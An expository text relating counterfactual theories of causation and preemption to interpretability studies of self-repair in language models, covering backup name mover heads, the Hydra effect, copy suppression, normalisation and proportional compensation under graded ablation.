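All these additions are meant to preserve the judgement that a preempting cause is a cause. David Coady has defended the simpler view that causation just is dependence, and Northcott (2021), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that preemption does not refute it. Each entry in the table shows whether the candidate counts as a cause of the effect.

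| Candidate cause | Dependence alone | Chains (1973) | With quasi-dependence (1986) | Chains of influence (2000) | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assassin's shot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy's throw | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's throw | No | No | No | Very slightly | No |
| One of two simultaneous hits | No | No, unless there is a joint intermediate | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
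| Sergeant's order | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Boulder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The simple view is right about Billy, the sergeant and the boulder without using chains or a measure of distance, but it is wrong about Suzy and the first assassin. A defender can say that the effect, described precisely enough, did depend on them, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a little later. This is the fragility answer again, and it also counts the dinner and the soldier who did not shoot as causes. It fails, too, if the backup would have produced the same event.

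The other option is to accept that the preempting event was not a cause. *How Effects Depend on Their Causes* has an example that makes this hard to believe. You press the button for the lift, and someone beside you would have pressed it if you had not. On the simple view, your pressing the button did not cause the lift to stop. Your pressing made no difference to whether the lift stopped, and that may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to press. But the simple view leaves your pressing out of the explanation of why the lift stopped, even though nobody else pressed the button.

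Andreas and Guenther (2022) take the opposite approach and treat causation as actual production. Their preliminary definition starts from a causal model in which both $c$ and $e$ occur. They delete information about which events occurred until the model no longer settles whether $e$ did, but keep all the dependences between events. If restoring $c$ then implies $e$, $c$ is a cause of $e$. When two rocks hit together, we can delete both hits and the shattering. Restoring either hit brings back the shattering, so each hit is a cause although the shattering depends on neither.

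However, this preliminary test seems to count backups as causes too readily. If we delete everything about the two assassins and restore only the second one's readiness to shoot, the dictator dies whether the first assassin shoots or the second does. The second assassin would then count as a cause without having fired, so a definition based on production needs a further condition to exclude him.

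## What happens when components of a language model are removed

Researchers can test directly for backup components in a language model by removing one component, running the model again and checking whether another takes over its function. They first documented this in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, while studying how it completes one kind of sentence.

### Name movers and their backups

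In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not the repeated name, "John". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

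"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers a final group, the name mover heads, away from "John". These heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name movers. For each head, they replaced its output along the path to the logits with its output on a sentence that has three unrelated names and therefore no obvious answer. (The change could also pass through later MLP layers, so this measures slightly more than the direct effect defined above.) The logit difference fell sharply when they did this to any of three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer number comes first, then the head). On average, 59 per cent of these heads' attention goes to the right name. A separate calculation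 from their weights showed that they copy names in general. When one of them attends to a name, that name is among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits.

Most groups in the circuit contained several heads with similar functions. To check whether they had missed any, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This preserved information about the grammar while removing information about the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, or about 0.18, even though the ablated heads had the largest positive direct effects on it.

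They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found that other heads now affected the logits directly. They called the eight with the strongest influence "backup name mover heads". These eight already do different things in the intact model. Four look much like weak name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

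The backups are hard to detect while the rest of the model is intact. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, the ranking picked out the eight backups only slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit without the backups or the heads that lower the names' logits. With everything else ablated, its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's output therefore can't reveal that its backups are missing. Detecting the omission requires removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the two again. When Wang and colleagues searched for the removals that made the two differ most, they found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09. Even the 26-head circuit therefore leaves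 out something that matters once parts of the network are gone.

The experiment used one small model and one type of sentence, and the researchers left the MLP layers intact. The 5 per cent is also an average, so we can't tell from it whether the compensation was nearly complete on every sentence or too weak on some and too strong on others. Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text the backup heads sometimes move names even in the intact model, so the term "backup" describes only their role in this task.

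### Whole layers and factual recall

Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout caused the compensation. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout. The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers and followed the recipe of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, but dropout might still make it stronger in models like GPT-2.

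The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and the model had to supply the last item, such as "baseball" after "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each of 1,209 prompts, the researchers first measured each attention and MLP layer's direct effect, which is how much it contributed to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They then ablated each layer at the final position by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and recorded how far that logit moved, which is the layer's total effect.

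Except in the late layers, a layer's contribution in the intact model was only weakly correlated with how much damage removing it caused.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues remeasured every layer's contribution after each ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had pushed the top token's logit down in the intact model pushed it down less after the ablation. The researchers called the increase in the later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because the replacement is usually weaker than the original.

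They measured the total compensation by adding up the changes in the contributions of all later layers. For each attention layer, they then plotted this sum against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line measures how large the compensation is relative to the direct effect, while the share of variance explained measures only how predictable it is. The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92 per cent of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer after the thirteenth, and in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit lowers it by about 0.6, as with component A in the invented example.

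The image of new heads growing also fits ablations at some layers better than others. After ablations early in the network, most of the response came from later attention layers. The balance shifted as the ablations moved deeper, and after ablations at layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that had stopped lowering the logit.

Removing a whole attention layer is coarse because it removes all of the layer's heads at once, and a later layer's response may be the sum of many heads that partly cancel each other. The prompts were also limited to short factual statements that the model can complete correctly, and the measurements cover only the logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that the later layer might also replace information that other components had been getting from the removed layer, and that testing this would require ablating several layers together.

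### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing entire layers was too drastic and that removing single heads would give cleaner results. They also wanted to test a wider range of text than narrow sets of prompts. So they ran a million tokens of training text through Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model from a family trained in many sizes on the same data. They ablated each head separately, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the token that actually came next. They calculated self-repair as described earlier, by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the logit.

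The meaning of a negative value for this difference depends on what the head was doing before it was removed. If the head was lowering the logit of the correct token, later components compensate for its removal by lowering that logit themselves, which makes the self-repair negative. If the head was raising the logit, a negative value means that later components did worse without it, which is the downstream breakage described earlier.

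For many heads in Pythia-1B, the average loss after ablation was smaller than the direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can change in response to the ablation. Pythia runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so no other head or MLP layer comes after the last attention layer.

Rushing and Nanda repeated the experiment on other sizes of Pythia and on other families, including GPT-2 and Llama. Because a head tends to have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In every family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

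The repair was rarely complete, and ablating a repaired head usually left a small but noticeable loss. The amount of repair differed so much between heads that no single percentage describes it, and Rushing and Nanda rejected the idea that late heads are all repaired by 70 per cent. They avoided reporting repair as a plain fraction of the direct effect, because dividing by a small direct effect produces absurdly large numbers.

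The results for single heads were noisy too. Four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M were each tested on 5,000 individual tokens. Two were clearly repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. When the repair exceeded the contribution, the model predicted the next token better without the head than with it. A third head had sizeable direct effects, but they were almost unrelated to what happened when it was removed.

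This variation matters for the comparison with Lewis, whose theory is about particular events. A head with an average self-repair of 0.3 might be repaired by that amount every time, or over-repaired on one token and not repaired at all on the next. In the second case, only some of the model's predictions depend on the head, and we can't identify them from the average.

The measure also provides little information about heads that work through other components, because it starts from the direct effect. For example, the heads that detect the repeated "John" add little to the logit of "Mary" themselves, so there is hardly any direct effect for later components to restore. Rushing and Nanda observe informally that two common types of such heads seem not to be repaired: heads that copy information from the preceding token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before.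 The comparison across families also doesn't show how much repair occurs on an ordinary token, because it used only the tokens where a head had its largest direct effect.

### Larger and newer models

These experiments left it unclear how self-repair changes with model size, because each used a different unit, task or method of ablation and their results can't be compared directly. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made a controlled comparison in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, testing six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the indirect-object task.

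In each model they identified the retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit as the name movers do in GPT-2 Small. To compare the models fairly, they removed the strongest heads from each until the lost direct contribution was roughly 0.8 logits, scaling down the last head where removing it entirely would have been too much. They matched the contribution rather than the number of heads because ten heads in one model may contribute much more than ten in another. They chose these interventions using 1,000 sentences and then applied them unchanged to 2,000 new ones.

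| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models had negative average falls, meaning they did slightly better after losing some of the heads that supply the answer, while the two largest made up for only about a third of the loss. Most of the change happened between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in the larger models of another family, OPT.

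The larger models still had backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues took the heads that had responded most helpfully to the ablation and held them at their original outputs. The loss then grew from 0.58 to 0.88, so these heads had been preventing a good part of the damage. One head was enough to cover 90 per cent of the attention heads' helpful response at 1 billion parameters, and it took 34 at 12 billion. Yet the changes in all the remaining attention heads, apart from those that normally suppress the name, added up to a gain of only 0.07 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model. Perhaps many heads respond in ways that cancel each other out, but the researchers have not tested this.

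Models of around 7 billion parameters do not always restore a third of what they lose. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 per cent in a model of almost exactly that size, but they ablated whole layers, used factual prompts and applied a different method of ablation. Even within one task, Gupta and colleagues compare only one trained model of each size, so another training run might have given a different result. Their error bars describe variation between sentences, not between training runs.

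The experiments also covered an older model, GPT-2 XL, the largest in the GPT-2 family. As more retrieval heads were removed, the total direct contribution lost eventually exceeded the model's entire advantage for the right name. On direct effects alone, the model should then have favoured the wrong name, but on average it still favoured the right one.

The amount of repair can also change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model further on the indirect-object task and used Rushing and Nanda's formula to track the self-repair of head 9.9, one of the original name movers. Self-repair increased steadily until the pattern abruptly changed. The experiment followed only one head, on the same task used for the training, and the paper's explanation, that the model acquires more backup name movers, is still a hypothesis.

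Some newer results that look like self-repair may have a simpler explanation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, in cases where a picture contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. Ablating them together changes the model's answer on many examples, and in 85.5 per cent of these, ablating any one head alone would not have changed it. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B the figure is 35.3 per cent, and one head accounts for most of the group's effect. A group of heads can withstand the loss of one without any compensation if together they contribute more than the answer needs. Removing a single head did weaken the answer from training slightly each time, but not enough to change the model's answer. Evidence of self-repair would have to show that other heads contributed more after the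 removal than before.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found little sign of backup circuits. In four models, it identified circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, then removed each circuit and ran the same automated search on what was left. The best replacement circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over a large part of the network. Removing an entire circuit is also a much more severe intervention than removing only its last step. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small can take over because the heads that identify the repeated name are still there. Without those heads, the backups would have little information to use.

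### The objection that ablated states are unnatural

When a researcher replaces a component's output, later components may receive a combination of inputs that no text would produce and that they never encountered in training. Their response might be an arbitrary result of their weights. In that case, it would tell us little about how they process ordinary text.

Rushing and Nanda take this objection seriously, partly because it changed their own view. When they first found self-repair, they assumed the models had learned it. They then discovered that part of it comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream whatever caused it to change. They now warn that more of it may be an uninteresting result of pushing a model into unfamiliar states.

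The worry extends beyond self-repair. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows, both in theory and by experiment, that common interventions often shift a network's internal states away from those that occur naturally. The size of the shift depends on the method. Zero ablation tends to be the worst. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that it could raise the logit of the correct token even though the head had been adding to that logit. Resample ablation is safer, but it inserts an output that the component produced on different text. If we give a name mover its output from a sentence about Alice while the rest of the network processes a sentence about Mary and John, the mixture may be as unnatural as a vector of zeros.

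An unnatural state can mislead by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching part of a component's activity appeared to succeed through such a dormant pathway, although others dispute how common this is. To create cases where the answer is known, the paper modifies an existing model by adding pathways that have no effect on a set of test prompts. If an intervention on those prompts then works through an added pathway, we know that the result misrepresents how the model normally computes its output. A backup head that responded only to ablation would be hard to distinguish from such a pathway.

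The objection doesn't affect estimates of a component's direct effect, which can be calculated from the intact run alone, at least for zero ablation. An unnatural state also doesn't make a counterfactual false or meaningless. On Lewis's account, the closest world in which Suzy doesn't throw normally contains a small violation of the laws of nature too. If a model produces nearly the same logits after an ablation, it is true that its output would have been nearly the same under that replacement. The objection does cast doubt on whether the result holds for other replacements, and whether it reveals anything about how the network operates without intervention.

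One way to reduce the doubt is to damage components without removing them. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4-bit precision, a crude version of the compression developers use to make models cheaper to run. In Pythia-410M, ten of these heads together lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. The heads were still responding to the text. However, the researchers deliberately chose a poor rounding method for this test, so it was not typical compression.

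Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, controlled the size of the disturbance more carefully. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on the other, so each neuron stayed between two values it really takes. At each step, they measured how much downstream parts of the network contributed to the verdict.

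Within this range, 68 of 81 downstream parts changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the disturbance. Of those, 52 counteracted it and 16 added to it. This suggests that compensation isn't merely a reaction to bizarre inputs. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two intermediate ones with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range. The ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't carry over to the network as a whole, because the researchers had picked parts whose weights are linked to words for truth and falsity. Although each neuron's value was natural, the model was still reading a true statement with a key neuron set partly or wholly as if the statement were false.

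Their scale also shows why ordinary ablations are hard to compare. Setting a neuron to zero might remove half of the relevant signal on one prompt and reverse it on another, depending on where zero lies between the two natural values. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe standard ablations as doses of unknown size. These differences in dose could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found from token to token, though they replaced whole heads on general text, where no such pair of values is available.

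Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in intact models, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. So at least one kind of response that could reduce the effect of an ablation also occurs during ordinary use. However, the researchers measured the overlap between whole vectors, not the effect on any logit. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

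## Mechanisms that produce self-repair

A later component can partly make up for the loss of an earlier one by adding more to the logit of the right answer or by subtracting less from it. GPT-2 Small does both when it completes the sentences about Mary and John, and researchers understand the second mechanism better.

### Copy suppression

In those sentences, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the right name and lower its logit, which seems to work against the model's answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on studying head 10.7 on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love", since a word that has just occurred often occurs again. Head 10.7 then attends from the last position to the first "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". On average this improves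 the model's predictions, although the head makes them worse on almost as many tokens as it makes them better.

The head's weights show that it can do this for nearly any token. When the researchers gave the head a token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token, it attended most strongly to that same token for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

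McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except lowering the logits of tokens that the model already predicts strongly. The head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the output probabilities. Measured by the size of the change in prediction error on each token, it kept only 45 per cent, so the head may do more than copy suppression.

In the intact model, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower that logit. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two heads attend to the name less and subtract less from its logit, which produces self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 per cent of the summed change. When the researchers altered only the input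 that these two heads get from the name movers, both heads attended about equally to the two names, which confirms that the name movers drive the suppression.

Head 11.10 also compensates for head 10.7. When 10.7 lowers a token's logit, the model predicts that token less strongly, so 11.10 has less to suppress. Without 10.7, 11.10 suppresses the token more.

The backup name movers compensate through a different mechanism. They copy names, as the name movers do, but attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied.

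| | While the name movers promote a name | Effect of attending to the name | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads | Attend to it more | Lower its logit | Attend less, lower it less |
| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raise its logit | Attend more, raise it more |

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. When the name movers promote "Mary", they add the unembedding vector of her name to the residual stream. To test whether the backup heads respond to this vector, McDougall and colleagues took the change that an ablation causes in the name movers' output, removed the part along the vector, and passed the rest on to the later heads. Most backup heads still responded in nearly the same way, so they must be reacting to something else that the name movers write, which the researchers could not identify. Head 10.7's preference for the right name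 also depended slightly more on these other directions than on the unembedding vector, so the simple description of copy suppression is incomplete even for the head that fits it best.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one task in one small model. McDougall and colleagues found suppressing heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, but they did not measure how much self-repair those heads produce.

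### Normalisation

Part of self-repair needs no attention head or neuron to respond. The derivation of the direct effect held the final normalisation factor at its value in the intact run. Call that value $S$, and let $S'$ be the value after an ablation. Suppose that only the normalisation comes after the ablated head. The model now divides the residual stream by $S'$ instead of $S$, which multiplies both the old logit and the change in the head's direct effect by $S/S'$. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

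$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the factor stays the same, the logit changes by exactly $\Delta DE$. If the factor shrinks, $S/S'$ is greater than one, and dividing by the smaller factor enlarges every logit. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss because the whole logit is much larger than one head's contribution to it. If the ratio were above about 1.034, the logit would rise.

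This somewhat overstates the benefit to the prediction, because the logits of rival tokens rise too. If a rival has a logit of 5 and the head contributed nothing to it, that logit rises by 0.10. The right token's lead then falls from 10 to 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of the expected 0.50.

Ablation tends to shrink the factor because $S$ is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. Components that favour the same token often add vectors pointing in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum. A replacement taken from unrelated text usually points in a different direction, so it does not restore the length.

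Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2 per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded one on 90.66 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the figures may not be typical.

To estimate the size of the effect more generally, they took the total self-repair of each head in several models and subtracted the changes in the contributions of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the remainder to normalisation and divided it by the head's direct effect. In many layers this ratio averaged around 30 per cent, again on the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

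This estimate is rough. On many tokens the remainder was larger than the direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda limited each value to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging. They acknowledge that an average of 30 per cent could partly mean that normalisation repairs more than the entire direct effect on 30 per cent of tokens. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. If self-repair restored half of a head's direct effect in total, and normalisation alone restored 30 per cent of the direct effect, normalisation would account for 60 per cent of the self-repair.

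### Erasure and the neurons that do it

Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the token that the model goes on to predict, and they lower it less once an ablation has removed an earlier source of support for that token. McGrath and colleagues call the lowering erasure. They use a toy model to show how it differs from a real takeover. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be an early component that normally equals $u$, and let the output be

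$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ is what a later component adds. If $f = -x$, the later component erases the early one completely and the output is always zero. Alternatively, $f$ could be zero as long as $x = u$ and equal to $u$ otherwise. The output is then always $u$, which the early component supplies when it is working and the later one supplies when it is not. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so the total effect alone cannot tell them apart.

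In practice, erasure is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda imagine a component that adds to a logit and a later one that removes 70 per cent of what was added. If A adds 2.0 and B responds by adding −1.4, together they contribute 0.6. Ablating A also removes B's response, so the logit falls by 0.6. The direct effect, total effect and self-repair are the same as in the earlier invented example, where ablating A changed B's contribution from 0.0 to 1.4. Here B's contribution changes from −1.4 to 0.0 because B no longer has A's output to erase, and no component has replaced A's contribution.

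Rushing and Nanda use the term anti-erasure for the weakening of erasure after an ablation. It requires B to respond to A. If some earlier component caused both A's contribution of 2.0 and B's contribution of −1.4, ablating A would leave B's contribution in place and the logit would fall by the full 2.0.

Copy suppression fits this pattern, and there attention heads do the erasing. To find which parts of an MLP layer do it, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and compared each neuron's contribution before and after, on the tokens where that layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so looking only at its total contribution would have missed the erasing neurons.

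A few neurons can account for a large part of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that contribute most change from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

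About 40 per cent of the neurons in the last layer change their contributions by small amounts in both directions, and many of these changes cancel out. The few most helpful neurons can therefore appear to supply more than the whole layer's compensation, so their total isn't the share of self-repair that erasure explains. Rushing and Nanda decided against giving a summary figure because small changes in the experiment could alter it. The 70 per cent that McGrath and colleagues measured in middle layers isn't that share either, since it combines weaker erasure with larger contributions from later attention layers.

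### A proportional response

An ablation compares two states of the network and does not test the states in between. In the original invented example, B contributed 0.0 while A was intact and 1.4 after A was removed. B might turn on only once A's signal is weak enough, or it might respond in proportion, adding 0.7 for each half of A's output that is removed.

Halving A's output would show whether B responds in proportion or acts as a switch. A and C would each contribute 1.0. If B responds in proportion, it would contribute 0.7, and the logit would be 2.7. If B is a switch, it would contribute either 0.0 or 1.4, and the logit would be 2.0 or 3.4. Deleting A completely would give a logit of 2.4 in both cases.

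Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the proportional kind of response and that earlier studies could not have discovered this, because they only deleted components. Their experiment with true and false statements varied the disturbance in steps. Suppose a neuron has the value $a$ on the statement that the model is reading and $a'$ on the partner statement with the opposite truth value. Let $m$ be the average of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. The researchers set the neuron to

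$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's value, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between them and no longer carries any information about which statement the model is reading.

The formula also gives the dose of a zero ablation. If a neuron's values on the two statements are 4 and −4, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = 0$. If they are 4 and 2, the result is $\lambda = -3$, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the partner statement.

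In each model, Ahmad and colleagues applied the dose to the one or two core neurons that carried over half of the verdict. They then measured what another part of the network, $r$, contributed to the gap in logits between the right verdict and the wrong one. To do this they gave $r$ the value it would have on the partner statement under a matching dose and recorded how much the gap fell. This measures a total effect, so it includes what $r$ does through later layers, unlike the direct effects in earlier studies of self-repair. They describe the results with a straight line:

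$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly and in which direction $r$ responds to the core neurons, and $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core neurons carry no information. Ahmad and colleagues call $r$ a counterweight if the slope is negative and a relay if it is positive. In the invented example, where $\lambda = 1$ when A is intact and $\lambda = 0$ when A is removed, B is a counterweight with $\text{own} = 1.4$ and $\gamma = -1.4$.

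The measured contributions of two strong counterweights, on true statements, were as follows.

| Dose $\lambda$ | Neuron in Gemma-2-9B | Neuron in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.42 | −2.86 |
| −1 | 0.47 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.06 | 2.93 |
| −5 | 1.18 | 3.95 |
| −7 | 1.22 | 4.08 |

Both neurons work against the correct answer in the intact model but support it at strong enough doses. We would expect this change of sign from a counterweight, because it opposes whatever the core neurons indicate. When they wrongly indicate "false", opposing them supports the correct answer, "true".

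Normalisation cannot account for this, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30 per cent, because removing a whole head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its opposite may not.

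The responses were already present before the models were trained to follow instructions. The counterweights made up for 11 to 27 per cent of the damage to the verdict in the original Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and for 6 to 11 per cent in the instruction-tuned versions. Both are much less than the compensation for the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

### How well the straight line fits

The 68 of 81 parts counted as following the rule had slopes reliably different from zero, but a switch could also produce such a slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, which is evidence that the response is proportional. They explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, and adding a curved term hardly changed the slopes. For Mistral, the prediction worked only after the researchers allowed true and false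 statements to have different intercepts.

Ahmad and colleagues note that the new doses lie between the old ones, so the test shows that a line fits the response well, but other smooth curves might fit well too. They claim a straight line only between doses of 1 and −1. The table supports this limit, since the Qwen neuron's contribution changes by 2.36 over that range and by 3.43 over the next step of the same size, before levelling off.

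The lines may also hide abrupt responses, because the researchers fitted them to averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly for each pair, but at a different dose each time, the average would still rise gradually. A proportional response on average is therefore weaker evidence about how the neuron responds to a single prompt. Curves for individual pairs would show whether it responds gradually or abruptly.

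Some independent evidence also suggests that responses are gradual. Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium back into that head's input. The more they added, the more the head's direct effect fell. They called such heads self-repressing. The experiment deletes nothing, but feeding a head several copies of its own output is also unnatural.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared the slopes with the network's weights. The more closely the core neurons' output vectors matched another part's input weights, the steeper that part's slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the responses depend on fixed connections in the network. But the degree of match doesn't predict whether a part will be a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts a part's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

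In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, the intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour reported on this task is the release of opposition that was active all along.

A negative slope isn't enough to establish that conclusion. B has a slope of −1.4 although it contributes nothing in the intact network. On the proportional account, it contributes nothing because other inputs lead it to add 1.4 and A's signal takes 1.4 away. But B could also be idle until A weakens. Only the shape of the response between the two extremes can distinguish these explanations. Three of the ten heads didn't follow the rule at all.

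Ahmad and colleagues present the proportional response as a single explanation of self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda doubted that there was one. These positions are fairly close, because proportionality describes how strongly a component responds, and several mechanisms could produce it. Copy suppression could do so by matching predicted tokens with earlier ones, and partial erasure could do so through the input weights of individual neurons. Normalisation works differently because it rescales everything at once. The experiment covered only one-word verdicts and parts of the network with recognisable links to words for truth and falsity, so nobody yet knows how widely the proportional response applies.

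### Why training would produce self-repair

As McGrath and colleagues point out, backups for a failure that never happens in normal use look like a waste of parameters.

Their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation, though it may strengthen the effect. That would fit with copy suppression being weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2, since the Pythia models were trained without dropout. But Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in using separate vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, and either difference could be responsible.

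McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident. Each training step adjusts all the weights at once, and an adjustment that helps on some texts might damage a component used on others. Backups would reduce the harm from this "natural dropout", even if they were useless after training. Evidence for this conjecture would have to show that components do fail during training and that compensation grows in response. The paper also mentions superposition, the storage of several features in overlapping sets of neurons, as an alternative explanation.

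Much self-repair may need no such explanation, because the mechanisms behind it serve other purposes. Copy suppression stops a model from repeating words too readily. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. One of several theories they offer as speculation is that training favours suppressing heads because they prevent confident mistakes. Normalisation is part of the model's design and would rescale the logits after an ablation regardless of training. In these cases, self-repair is a side effect, which explains why it exists despite having no use in normal operation.

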